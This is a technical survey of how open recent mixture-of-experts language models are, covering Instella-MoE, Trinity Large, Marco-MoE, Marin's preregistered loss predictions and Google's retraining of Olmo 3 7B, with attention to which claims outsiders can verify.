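| Grade-school maths | 51.0 | 74.6 | 81.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 14.5 | 48.0 | 65.7 |
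| Long texts (HELMET) | 2.1 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| Long texts (RULER) | 0.1 | 80.2 | 79.4 |
| Average of 12 tests, final chat or reasoning model | 25.6 | 72.0 | 73.2 |

Instella-MoE's base model is clearly ahead of both on short texts, but some of the other models' scores look odd. Olmo 3 7B does worse on MMLU than the older and smaller OLMoE, which scores 62.5% in this comparison, 54.1% in its own paper and 42.8% in EMO's. Google's Gemma-4-E4B scores 48.8% on the easy ARC science questions, while the older Llama-3.2-3B scores 85.3%. The test format probably suited some models badly. Because the weights are public, an outsider can rerun the whole comparison in one format.

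Instella-MoE's lead over Olmo 3 7B after post-training comes entirely from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, where it scores 61.2% and Olmo 3 7B scores 45.5%. Without GPQA, Instella-MoE averages 74.3 and Olmo 3 7B averages 74.4. Olmo 3 7B is better at following instructions, while Instella-MoE is slightly better at competition mathematics.

Knowing the training data also helps readers interpret the scores. Long-context training first lowered Instella-MoE's grade-school maths score from 77.1% to 62.8%, and a second phase raised it to 81.5%. More than half of that phase's data was mathematics, including 329 million tokens of synthetic problems in the style of the test, so the score is weaker evidence of general ability. The second phase also weakened long-text performance. Before it, the model beat Olmo 3 7B on both long-text tests, but AMD doesn't list that version among its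 releases.

### Letting GPUs send while they compute

Instella-MoE spreads each layer's 64 routed experts over eight GPUs, so the GPUs must send each token's vector to those that hold its experts, then send the experts' outputs back. In a standard block the GPUs wait during both transfers, because the experts need the result of attention as input, and attention in the next block needs the experts' outputs.

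AMD's design, FarSkip-Collective, avoids the waiting by giving each step a slightly older vector. Let $h_{k-1}$ be the vector that leaves block $k-1$, $a_k$ the vector attention adds in block $k$, and $r_{k-1}$ the vector the routed experts added in block $k-1$.

| | Attention in block $k$ reads | Routed experts in block $k$ read |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $h_{k-1}$ | $h_{k-1}+a_k$ |
| FarSkip-Collective | $h_{k-1}-r_{k-1}$ | $h_{k-1}$ |

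The model can now send tokens to their experts while attention is still running, and run the next attention layer while the experts' outputs are being sent back. Each output is still added to the vector when it arrives, so a layer misses only the newest one. In the OpenMoE paper, Xue and colleagues had already proposed starting the experts earlier.

The change raised pretraining throughput by 12.7%, which shortens a run by about 11%. For generating text, Liu and colleagues report 39.2% more throughput up to the first token. AMD's announcement, *Introducing Instella-MoE*, describes this as a 39.2% reduction in the time to the first token, but a 39.2% rise in throughput reduces the time by only 28%.

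To test whether the older vectors hurt quality, the team trained two models on 200 billion tokens each with the same settings and random seed. The model with the change averaged 50.38 over fifteen tests, and the model without it averaged 50.33. A third model, which averaged 49.86, had neither this change nor *gated attention*, which scales each number in the attention output by a factor between 0 and 1. The team credits the gate with the improvement over the third model, especially in programming. On the 164 programming problems in HumanEval+, the three models solved 39, 44 and 36, respectively. Each result comes from one run, and these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

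The comparison makes it unlikely that FarSkip-Collective does serious harm early in training. But the comparison covers less than 3% of the final run, and OLMoE's problem with starting weights appeared only after 450 billion tokens. The finished model shows that a full run with FarSkip-Collective can succeed, but there is no full run without it to compare it with.

### Routing drift in preference tuning

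In preference tuning, a developer shows the model pairs of answers and adjusts its weights to favour the better one. AMD used a common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). At first, DPO made Instella-MoE less accurate, although the same recipe had not reduced accuracy in a dense model.

The team suspected the load-balancing mechanisms. Instella-MoE relies mainly on DeepSeek's method, which adjusts the bias on each expert's score by 0.001 after every step, up for underused experts and down for overloaded ones. Instella-MoE also uses a weak load-balancing loss. During DPO, the learning rate was 1/5,000 of its pretraining peak, so the weights hardly changed. The bias doesn't depend on the learning rate, so it kept changing at its pretraining speed. It could therefore send tokens to new experts much faster than those experts could learn to handle them.

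Liu and colleagues ran DPO twice, once with both mechanisms on and once with both off, and compared each result with the model before DPO. With balancing on, DPO changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens, and the sets of six experts before and after had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.42, or about three and a half experts in common. With balancing off, only 5% of tokens changed their top expert, and the similarity was 0.94. This is strong evidence that balancing caused the drift. The run without balancing raised the average over twelve tests from 71.6 to 72.7.

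The evidence that drift caused the lower accuracy is weaker, and AMD calls the link a hypothesis in its announcement. The report gives no test scores for the run with balancing on. It also doesn't separate the effects of the two mechanisms, though the bias is the more likely cause because the low learning rate weakens the effect of the balancing loss. Muennighoff and colleagues had found a small benefit from removing that loss when they fine-tuned OLMoE, which has no such bias.

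Outsiders could finish this experiment. Anyone can measure the 5% drift by comparing the released weights before and after DPO. They could also repeat the tuning with just the bias on or just the loss on, which needs only the public answer pairs and probably a single server with eight GPUs.

AMD froze the routing more directly in reinforcement learning. One program generated the answers and another updated the weights, and the two could pick different experts for the same token. AMD therefore recorded the experts chosen during generation and had the training program reuse them.

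### What Arcee published

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, name only the model checkpoints as available.

| | Instella-MoE | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | All six stages | Base, lightly tuned and reasoning versions |
| Checkpoint from the middle of pretraining | None | One, after 10 trillion tokens |
| Training data | Public, from other publishers | Private |
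| Training code | Published | Not among the released items |
| Settings | Published as files | Main ones printed in the report |
| Logs | Chart of the loss only | Chart of the loss only |

The company DatologyAI prepared Trinity Large's data and generated over 8 trillion tokens of it by having models rewrite web pages and code. The models turned some pages into questions and answers. Outsiders can't search this text for test questions, so they can't rule out that it raised the model's benchmark scores.

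Trinity Large's report and release post give different sizes for the training phases. According to the report, Arcee sampled the 17 trillion tokens proportionally from a 20-trillion-token mix with phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion, which gives phases of about 11, 3.4 and 2.6 trillion. Arcee AI's release post, *Trinity Large*, gives 10, 4 and 3 trillion.

Arcee also released a checkpoint from the middle of training, called TrueBase, which it saved before lowering the learning rate and trained without instruction data. Outside researchers could compare it with the finished base model to measure router saturation between 10 and 17 trillion tokens, a scale no fully open MoE has reached. Each checkpoint takes about 800 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so the measurement requires a server with eight large GPUs.

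Arcee says it spent $20 million on four models in six months, including salaries and data. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that this was about half the venture capital the company had raised. Arcee had budgeted for just over 30 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 GPUs, and pretraining took 33. Little was left for post-training, and Sirovatka and colleagues describe the first chat version as preliminary. They also tested the extension to long texts mainly on one quick search task.

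### Six fixes at once

The time limit also affected what Arcee learned from its failures. In the first runs of Trinity Large, the load on the experts initially looked balanced, then drifted until some experts collapsed and the loss stopped improving. The team tried a lower learning rate and two changes to the normalisation, and each helped for a while.

They then made six changes at once. They replaced the balancing method, went back from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, added a balancing loss that works within each text, and used ordinary feed-forward networks in the first six layers instead of the first three. They also stopped tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence, and added a penalty on large scores for the next token. The next run stayed balanced to the end.

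Sirovatka and colleagues say they had no time to find out which change was responsible. The score penalty cannot have been the initial fix, because a bug set its weight to zero until the team noticed and switched it on partway through.

They give most attention to the new balancing method. DeepSeek's rule moves each bias by a fixed step, so the bias can never settle and keeps jumping around its best value. Arcee's method makes the step depend on the size of the imbalance:

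$$\Delta b_i=\lambda\tanh\!\Big(\kappa\,\frac{\bar n-n_i}{\bar n}\Big)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received and $\bar n$ is the average over all experts. Arcee set $\lambda$ to 0.0005 and $\kappa$ to 2. An expert with twice the average load gets a step of −0.00048, close to the maximum size, while one 10% above average gets only −0.0001. The method also recentres the steps and averages each one with earlier steps to reduce noise. The argument is sensible, but the team had tested the method only briefly and at very small scale.

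Arcee's other comparisons were internal too. In a small test, a new way of mixing long documents into batches reduced a measure of batch unevenness by 46%. The team adopted it for the last phase of Trinity Large's training, where the measure fell by a factor of about four. The data mix changed at the same time, so the larger drop can't be attributed to the new method alone. Trinity Large also uses gated attention and a shared expert, but Arcee published no test of either. Instella-MoE has shared experts as well, which AMD didn't test, although OLMoE's team had found no benefit from them.

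### Which claims outsiders can check

For Instella-MoE, most claims are open to some kind of check.

| Claim about Instella-MoE | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| It beats OLMoE and Olmo 3 7B on average | Reanalyse, by running the released models |
| Routing hardly changed in DPO with balancing off | Reanalyse, by comparing two released checkpoints |
| Routing drifted with balancing on | Retrain the DPO stage |
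| FarSkip-Collective speeds up pretraining by 12.7% | Time the released code for a short while on AMD GPUs |
| FarSkip-Collective doesn't reduce quality | Retrain two models on 200 billion tokens each |
| Averaging three mid-training models beats each of them | Retrain that stage three times from the released pretraining checkpoint |
| Choosing examples by the model's errors beats random choice | Replicate with other judge models |

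Averaging models reportedly gave 80.9, compared with 79.7 for the best single model. AMD released only the averaged model, so checking the gain requires new training.

Trinity Large's finished models are as easy to test as Instella-MoE's, given a large enough server. Everything about how it got there is harder.

| Claim about Trinity Large | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| The base model scores 82.6% on MMLU | Reanalyse |
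| It handles texts of 512,000 tokens after training on 256,000 | Reanalyse |
| It generates text faster than similar models | Reanalyse, by timing the models on the same server |
| Expert load stayed balanced throughout the main run | Reanalyse at two points, trust for the rest |
| The new balancing method helps keep training stable | Replicate in another model |
| The new way of mixing documents steadies training | Replicate in another model, with other data |
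| DatologyAI's data made the model better | Trust |
| The project cost $20 million | Trust |

Even someone with 2,048 GPUs couldn't retrain Trinity Large, because its training data is unavailable. They could train a similar model with the same settings on different data, but any difference in the results might come from the data.

### Marco-MoE and Nemotron

Alibaba's Marco-MoE and NVIDIA's Nemotron also belong on this scale. Marco-MoE is a family of small multilingual models, the larger of which has 17.3 billion total parameters and 0.86 billion active ones. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the family fully open in *Marco-MoE*. Nemotron matters here mainly for its training data, which AMD and Alibaba both drew on.

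| Project | Pretraining data open to outsiders | What still stands in the way of an exact retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Instella-MoE | Eight public collections | Proportions missing from the report; collections may change |
| Marco-MoE | Named sources with their share in each of four phases | The starting model's data; an internal web crawl |
| Nemotron | Large sets of web text, mathematics, code, and questions and answers | Anything NVIDIA trained on but didn't publish |
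| Trinity Large | None | All of the data |

Jiang and colleagues describe Marco-MoE's data mix in more detail than AMD describes Instella-MoE's. They also mention their own English web crawl, but the table of sources doesn't list it and the first-phase shares add up to 100% without it, so a reader can't tell whether or where they used it.

The starting model is a bigger obstacle. Marco-MoE is upcycled from Qwen3-0.6B, a dense model that another part of Alibaba trained on undisclosed data. The team cut its feed-forward layers into slices, copied the slices to make 256 small experts, and partly reset the copies, as Nakamura and colleagues had done. They report 1.56 × 10²³ FLOPs of training compute for the larger model, but training on 5.1 trillion tokens accounts for only about a sixth of that. The total matches if it also includes training Qwen3-0.6B on 36 trillion tokens. If so, about five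 sixths of the compute behind a "fully open" model went into a stage that outsiders can't repeat, using data they can't search for test questions. The later stages are much more open, and AIDC-AI, the Alibaba group that hosts the models, lists the larger base model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

About 73% of the data in Marco-MoE's first training phase comes from datasets with Nemotron in their names, some with translations added by Alibaba. Four of Instella-MoE's eight pretraining collections also come from NVIDIA.

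## Marin's publicly documented training runs

The Marin project publishes its plans before a training run starts and its logs during the run, whereas AMD and Arcee described their models after training, when they already knew which choices had worked. David Hall and Percy Liang created Marin at Stanford University in 2024. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), all of Marin's full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit that aims to bring frontier AI to academia. The team started with dense models and then moved to MoEs. Its largest MoE, trained on public data, has 535 billion total and 23 billion active parameters, making it larger than Trinity Large.

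### Working in public

*Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes Marin as an "open lab" that shares the code, data, experiments, settings and logs behind a model as well as the model itself. Each large run now has a GitHub page that sets out the architecture, the data and the expected result, and the loss appears on a public dashboard as training proceeds. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links many smaller experiments to their discussions and logs. One compares ways of turning web pages into text and concludes that keeping some of the formatting lowers the loss. A note beside another describes its result as an apparent loose end.

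According to Marin's retrospective, the team did not plan the training phases of Marin 8B, its first large model, in advance. After 3.78 trillion tokens, the team began annealing the model on better data. It then found it had more time, so it raised the learning rate again, changed the data and continued to 12.75 trillion tokens. Someone who saw only the final recipe could easily think the team had planned this sequence. The model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests, as Hall reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026).

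Training the next model, with 32 billion parameters, went less smoothly. One person kept the run going on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The loss kept spiking, and Liang posted a chart of the spikes during training. Some people replied that the run was doomed, while others thought it would be fine as long as the loss recovered quickly, which it did at first, according to Marin's write-up of the episode. The worst instability came around steps 70,000 to 80,000, according to Marin's retrospective on the 32B model. The main remedy was QK-norm, the rescaling inside the attention layer that OLMoE also uses.

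Outsiders can see in the logs when the spikes began and stopped. The logs are weaker evidence of why, because the team made other changes too and there is no second 32B run without QK-norm for comparison.

### Predicting the loss before training

Marin joined Open Athena in 2025 and grew from one full-time engineer to ten. Hall says the aim for the following year was to replace improvisation with science and infrastructure. Much of that work went into predicting how a large run would end.

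Researchers preregister a prediction when they publish it before they have the result, so that they cannot adjust it afterwards. Marin's predictions use a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as training compute grows. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a recipe that gives the model's size, number of training tokens and learning rate for any compute budget.
2. Train small models with this recipe at several budgets.
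3. Fit a curve to their final losses.
4. Extend the curve to the large budget and publish the loss it gives.
5. Train the large model with the same recipe and compare.

A common form for the curve is

$$L(C)=L_\infty+a\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the compute in FLOPs, $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that the fit determines. Suppose small runs with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs end at losses of 2.700, 2.453 and 2.257. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.247 and the next by 0.196, which is 0.79 times as much. If the pattern holds, another tenfold increase will lower it by about 0.156, so the prediction for 10²³ FLOPs is 2.101.

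Small percentage misses matter because the curve is so flat. In this invented example, a model that ends 1% above the prediction has done only as well as the curve predicts for 30% less compute. A 0.2% miss corresponds to about 7% less compute.

The team first tested the procedure on Delphi, a set of dense models. The largest has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOPs to train. Its final loss was within 0.2% of a prediction made from runs about 300 times smaller, according to the page for another Delphi model, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

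Marin released the Delphi checkpoints, repeats of the larger runs with different random seeds, the code that rebuilds the data, and the numbers behind each chart with links to the logs. Anyone can refit the curve on an ordinary computer, and a group with some GPUs could also retrain the small models, so only the last step needs a large run. Retraining the released 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP model, for example, would take about 250 hours on one H100 GPU running at a third of its peak speed.

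Marin also forecasts benchmark scores, which takes more steps. Below about 10²¹ FLOPs, accuracy stays near chance even as the model assigns steadily more probability to the right answers. The team therefore predicts those probabilities from compute, then converts them to accuracy using a curve fitted to other groups' models. An error in either step carries through to the forecast.

### The 129-billion-parameter model

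In spring 2026 the team applied the method to an MoE with 129 billion total and 16 billion active parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. An MoE's loss is harder to forecast than a dense model's because the recipe must also set how the experts change with scale. Before launch the team published a predicted loss of 2.252 (Liang, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, 2026). The run finished within 1% of that figure. According to the summary printed with Liang's post, it beat the prediction, which would put the final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25.

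Hall reports that, on Google's TPU v4 chips, the new recipe was 6.7 times as fast as the dense Delphi recipe in theory and 3.6 times as fast in practice. The theoretical figure presumably counts only arithmetic, so the gap resembles the one between OLMoE's threefold and twofold savings.

These figures compare two whole recipes, so some of the gain may come from changes other than the experts. A dense model trained with 6.7 times the compute would also be far larger than any in the Delphi suite, so the comparison probably depends on extrapolating the dense curve beyond the sizes the team trained.

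### Snowball

Marin's next MoE, Snowball, has 67 billion total parameters and 2 billion active ones, and trained on 10 trillion tokens. The run took about as much compute as the 129B model's, but Snowball trained on 5,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 60 for the 129B model. Having few active parameters makes a model fast at generating text, which helps in reinforcement learning, where the model must produce many attempts.

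Snowball also finished within 1% of its loss target, without spikes. Feuer reports in *Post-Training in the Open* (2026) that it took a tenth of the compute of Marin 32B, yet its base model did better on the tests the team had used at Marin 32B's launch.

Open Athena released the post-trained version in October 2026. Feuer says everything needed to reproduce it is public on GitHub and on Discord, a chat service. The team made more than 100 post-trained variants and published a map of them, with the data, code and reasoning for each. The released version descends from a chain of 14 models connected by 15 links, which include training on example answers, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and merging the weights of several models. Most variants got worse on at least some tests. A paper about the finished model would normally omit those variants, but they are useful to anyone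 deciding what to try next.

Public records are not always easy to use. Looking up a setting on a chat server is awkward, and Open Athena recommends that newcomers start with a command-line tool for asking questions about Marin's files. Snowball was the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. One of them, Harshit Varma of the University of California, Berkeley, used a new fine-tuning method to make Snowball better at working in a computer terminal.

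Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size and about level with OpenAI's gpt-oss, which came out in August 2025. Snowball's average rank among its peers across all the tests was 8.13 and gpt-oss's was 8.93, where lower is better. The team's statistical test can distinguish two models only if their average ranks differ by at least 4.14, so the results are consistent with the two being level but don't rule out a sizable difference. When the team adjusted for training compute, Snowball ranked first, though not significantly ahead of the second model. Feuer calls the adjustment method immature.

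### The shortage of open post-training data

Feuer says post-training is hard for an open project partly because of a lack of public data. Other new laboratories buy private datasets and hire engineers to build private training software. Marin can't do this and still let outsiders repeat its work.

In *There is no posttraining data commons* (2026), Hall explains why the web doesn't fill the gap in posttraining data. Pretraining uses documents, and people had already put trillions of tokens' worth online for other reasons. Reinforcement learning uses tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly from the same starting point. Each task needs a preserved environment, a stated goal, tools, and a grader for the outcome. People do useful tasks all day but rarely record them in this form.

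Software is the main exception, because programmers keep old versions of their code, describe the changes they want and write automatic tests. Even there, most of the material is unusable. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, started with a little over 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 were accepted changes that came with a description of the problem and changed a test. About 80% of those would not run, often because nobody could rebuild the old version of the software, which left 2,294 tasks.

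OpenAI later hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of these tasks. They rejected more than two thirds, many for unclear instructions or unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500. An audit found that about a sixth of the 500 were also broken. If the reviewers' rejection rate held for the whole set, about one in 160 of the original code changes would have become a sound task.

Hall compares the work to manufacturing because the missing information may never have been written down. For now, this limits what full openness can achieve, since a project can publish all its files and still trail companies that paid for better tasks.

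### The run of 535 billion parameters

Marin started its largest run in August 2026, on 768 Nvidia GPUs paid for by a charitable gift. The team wanted the best model they could finish by December, and that deadline shaped the design. Dial, who led the design, explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) that they asked every week whether to keep tuning the software or launch. Dial also preferred designs close to the two earlier MoEs, because the evidence that those models train stably would not have applied to a very different design.

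Each layer has 384 routed experts, 8 of them active per token, and two shared experts. The team wrote its own software to spread the experts across GPUs, which allowed 535 billion total parameters instead of 360 billion with the same number of active parameters. Wojdyla describes the drawbacks in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (2026). Each expert has a fixed capacity, as in OpenMoE, and 3.4% of token-to-expert assignments exceeded it and were dropped. A token that loses one of its experts still passes through the shared ones. To keep the load even, the team at first trained on sequences of only about 4,000 tokens. The GPUs reached 21.5% of their theoretical speed.

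Before the launch, the team trained four smaller versions with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters. According to Huxiu's Chinese report *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), training them took about 1% of the main run's 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. That 1% is close to the compute used for OLMoE's entire training.

The small runs used to make the prediction also exposed faults. Gradients behaved abnormally until the team penalised large scores for the next token, the same kind of penalty that a bug had disabled at Arcee. Dial adds that without the penalty, the loss blew up when training ran unusually long. In another test, raising the learning rate for the table of token vectors by a fifth increased the largest gradient spike from 6 to 60 times the typical size. A rare calculation error made the output layer's weights collapse in about one in ten runs. Dial links each problem to its public discussion.

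The training data comes from 152 public datasets containing 25 trillion tokens. Held explains the selection in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (2026). The team removed duplicates, deleted documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark's answers, and sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality. They trained more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark results from the mixture. The code and the results of the small runs are public, so outsiders can question the choice in detail. Because the team chose the mixture for its benchmark results, the finished model's scores on the same benchmarks will probably overstate its ability somewhat.

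Marin records the exact version of most datasets but doesn't host copies, so that the original creators keep control. Held accepts that this makes the runs somewhat less reproducible, because the mix includes a newer version of The Stack, which still loses files as programmers withdraw their code.

Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens and nearly four weeks ahead of the date Open Athena had announced. The model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures prediction error on a fixed collection of texts, had been forecast from runs 300 times smaller. In early September, about two weeks into the roughly eleven-week run, Hall wrote that training was going "almost boringly well" and matching the predictions. That early report doesn't establish that the finished model met the forecast.

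| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens | Final loss against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model | 25 | 25 | 600 billion | Within 0.2% |
| 129B MoE | 129 | 16 | 1 trillion | Within 1% |
| Snowball | 67 | 2 | 10 trillion | Within 1% |
| 535B MoE | 535 | 23 | 18 trillion | On track in early September |

The 535B forecast is also a weaker test than the others. Open Athena called it a lower bound because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. They changed the data mix twice, lengthened the sequences to about 16,000 and then 65,000 tokens, and replaced the software that moves tokens between GPUs. A score better than the forecast could therefore mean that the scaling law was right and the changes helped, or that the law was too optimistic and the changes made up for it. Only a second run without the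 changes could show which explanation is correct.

### What a correct prediction is evidence for

A preregistered prediction lets outsiders test, without retraining anything, how well the developers understand their own recipe. The predicted loss is on a dated public page and the actual loss is in a public log, so a reader can compare them in minutes. The developers can't choose a formula after seeing the result or quietly drop a run that went badly. Arcee, by contrast, explained Trinity Large's stability only after the run had worked.

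Random seeds hardly changed the loss in Li and colleagues' runs, so an error of close to 1% is more likely to have come from a slightly wrong fitted curve than from chance.

Accurate predictions are also encouraging for groups that can run only small experiments, since they show that small runs can be informative about large ones. But the evidence covers only the loss of one fixed recipe. It doesn't show that a design that beats another at small scale will also do so at large scale, and both Falke and colleagues' balancing experiments and OLMoE's trouble with starting weights are reasons to doubt that it will.

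The more serious limitation is that the same team made the prediction and the model, with the same code and data. If a bug in the routing software made every model 3% worse, the curve drawn from the small runs would be 3% too high and the large run would still match it, so the accurate prediction would not reveal the bug. Data errors can go undetected in the same way. Marin's filter catches exact matches with benchmark answers, but a reworded test question would pass it and could raise the scores of small and large models alike.

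The team's record also includes only runs they expected to be predictable. Dial's preference for familiar designs is sensible with a deadline, but it means the three successes are weak evidence of how well the method would work on an unusual architecture. And a model can match its predicted loss without being especially good, as Snowball did.

An independent group could test for shared errors with fairly little compute by writing its own training code, following the Delphi recipe at the small budgets and checking whether its losses fall on Marin's curve. If they did, a bug in Marin's code would be unlikely to explain the agreement, although a flaw in the shared data could still affect both sets of results.

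## An outside team retrains Olmo 3 7B

Training the same model with different software can expose a bug that Marin's predictions would miss because it affects all of Marin's models, small and large. Engineers at Google retrained Ai2's Olmo 3 7B this way in 2026. The model is dense, so the run provides no evidence about experts or routers, but it shows how far outsiders can get when a developer publishes everything. No MoE seems to have been through the same test.

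### What Ai2 released

Ai2 published Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) calls the release a "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency behind the models. The release includes the training code, the logs, the test suite, and the tools used to remove duplicates and test questions from the data. According to the paper, Ai2 released all of this because many useful changes to a model have to be made partway through its development, which isn't possible with only the finished weights.

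For the 7B model, the text comes in three layers.

| Stage | Tokens in training | Pool that Ai2 selected from | Small sample for cheap experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion | 9 trillion | 150 billion |
| Midtraining | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10 billion |
| Long-context training | 50 billion | 640 billion | None listed |

An outsider can repeat the training with the first layer alone. With the pools, they can also select the text differently and see whether Ai2's selection helped. Ai2 published the data for its chat and reasoning versions as well. The family included no MoE, although Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from the Olmo team, lists MoEs among the things to build next.

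### What the copy shared with the original

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on Nvidia GPUs with PyTorch code. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained the 7B model on Google's TPU chips with MaxText, a separate training program built on Google's JAX framework. They kept Ai2's architecture and core recipe, and ran all 1.41 million steps of pretraining, about 5.93 trillion tokens. Then they repeated midtraining, the second stage of training.

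The copy also trained on the same files. According to MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, the program downloads text that Ai2 has already tokenized, using Ai2's list of files. It joins the documents end to end, cuts them into sequences of 8,192 tokens and lets a document run across a cut, as Ai2's code does. It also ignores the loss on any sequence that repeats a phrase of up to 13 tokens at least 32 times. A team working from a paper alone would probably get some of these details wrong.

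The Google team used a single smooth learning-rate schedule, while Ai2 had joined two schedules together. The Google team also counts its use of the public data mix as a simplification, so the training text may not match Ai2's run exactly.

An earlier attempt to replicate a related model, Ai2's first OLMo 7B, followed the original less closely. Hall's *Olmo 7B Replication* used the same tokenizer and data but a different normalisation layer, so that change could have caused a gap between the two loss curves. The Google team tried a faster attention layout, with 16 wide heads instead of 32 narrow ones, but only in a side run of 120 billion tokens.

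To judge the copy, Amirkhanyan and colleagues compared its training loss with Ai2's published curve and compared the two models on held-out text, which neither had trained on. The loss followed Ai2's curve throughout and matched it at the end. They report that the held-out measurements also matched in both stages.

The team would have been wrong to aim for identical weights, because training runs can diverge even when they share starting weights and data. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes one outsider's attempt to repeat the start of training for Pythia, a family of dense models from the non-profit group EleutherAI. The attempt copied a 70-million-parameter model, using the published starting weights and the same data. After 128 steps, the cosine similarity between the copy's weights and the original's was 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction. After 1,000 steps,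 it was 0.93.

The Pythia experiment still found evidence that one published model may be mislabeled. This 2.8-billion-parameter model has "deduped" in its name, which should mean that EleutherAI removed duplicate documents from its training data. In every setup, however, a copy trained on the ordinary data came closer to the published weights than a copy trained on the deduplicated data. The differences are tiny, for example 0.999992 against 0.999990. But the 70-million-parameter model, which nobody suspected of being mislabeled, showed the opposite result, as expected. The author calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. Some of the published checkpoints also turned out to be duplicates of each other, so even a fully open release can contain mistakes that surface only when someone tries to use it.

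### Checks along the way

The Google team's first test was on the converted weights. They ran the same input through MaxText and through a reference version in PyTorch, and measured the distance between the two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{w}p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p(w)$ and $q(w)$ are the probabilities that the two programs assign to the next token $w$, and identical predictions score 0. The result was about 0.0015, which is the score if one program gives two words 50% each and the other gives them 52.7% and 47.3%. On full-length sequences in 16-bit arithmetic, the programs agreed on the most likely token 98.75% of the time.

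This test catches errors in the architecture but not in the training loop. To check the training loop, the team stopped a run, resumed it from a saved copy and compared it with an uninterrupted run. The losses matched to three decimals at every step. Later a machine failed during midtraining, and the resumed run repeated 127 steps with the same logged losses. Exact resumption is possible because the text at any step depends only on the random seed, the step number and the share of the data a machine reads. These checks compare MaxText with itself, so they are evidence of consistency but not of agreement with Ai2.

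At one point the copy seemed to be beating Ai2's model, but a test on held-out text showed that the gain was memorisation, and the team traced it to a bug in the data loader. Presumably the loader was repeating text, so the training loss partly measured memory instead of prediction on fresh text. Someone who compared only the loss curves could have mistaken this for a real improvement.

A bug like this would probably mislead more in an MoE than in a dense model. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reports that MoEs overfit more to repeated data. In its models with 80 million active parameters, repeating the data 32 times increased the rise in loss from removing one expert 1.1-fold with 16 experts and 2.3-fold with 128 smaller ones. Someone retraining OLMoE with a faulty loader could therefore find experts that look more specialised than the original's and mistake this for a real difference.

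### What the retraining leaves open

The main run started from Ai2's own initial weights. To see whether this mattered, the team also started a run from MaxText's random weights and followed it for about 50,000 steps, or 3.5% of pretraining. Its training loss was slightly lower than Ai2's. But those steps covered only roughly 210 billion tokens, and in OLMoE's experiments a poor choice of starting weights caused no visible trouble until about 450 billion. The team also compared only training loss, which the loader bug had already shown to be unreliable by itself.

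The team has written recipes for long-context training and post-training but has not run them, so it has not reproduced the finished Olmo 3 base model or the chat and reasoning versions.

The test is also only partly independent. The author list includes an "Ai2 Team", and Google has a commercial interest in showing that its chips and software can match a GPU run. Neither is a reason to doubt the match, because Ai2 published its curve long before. But the Google engineers could ask Ai2 about anything the files left unclear, so the project doesn't establish that the release is sufficient by itself.

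As with Marin's forecasts, a flaw in the shared text would affect both models and go unnoticed. A faithful copy also cannot show that Ai2's choices, such as its new methods of selecting tokens, were good.

### No comparable retraining of an MoE

As of December 2026, no outside team appears to have published a full retraining of OLMoE or any other MoE language model. The closest candidate is an "OLMoE replication" in Marin's list of experiments. Marin concluded that an MoE beat a dense model of similar size in training and evaluation, although it used the chips less efficiently. This replicates one OLMoE finding, but nothing in the entry suggests that Marin ran OLMoE's own training recipe to the end.

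One test in *929 MoE*, Marin's log of its MoE tests from spring 2025, compared an MoE modelled on Mixtral, with about 13 billion active parameters, with a dense model of 13 billion. Each trained on 42 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used to train OLMoE. The MoE did better for the same number of steps or the same amount of computation, but worse for the same training time, because its code used the chips a third less efficiently. OLMoE, by contrast, had done better for the same training time as well.

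The log covers two more of OLMoE's questions. The load-balancing loss clearly helped in short runs, but by only about 0.01 in longer ones. Replacing one of the two routed experts with a shared expert left the training loss about the same, as in OLMoE, and raised chip efficiency by 6%. A developer might therefore want shared experts for speed even if they don't improve quality.

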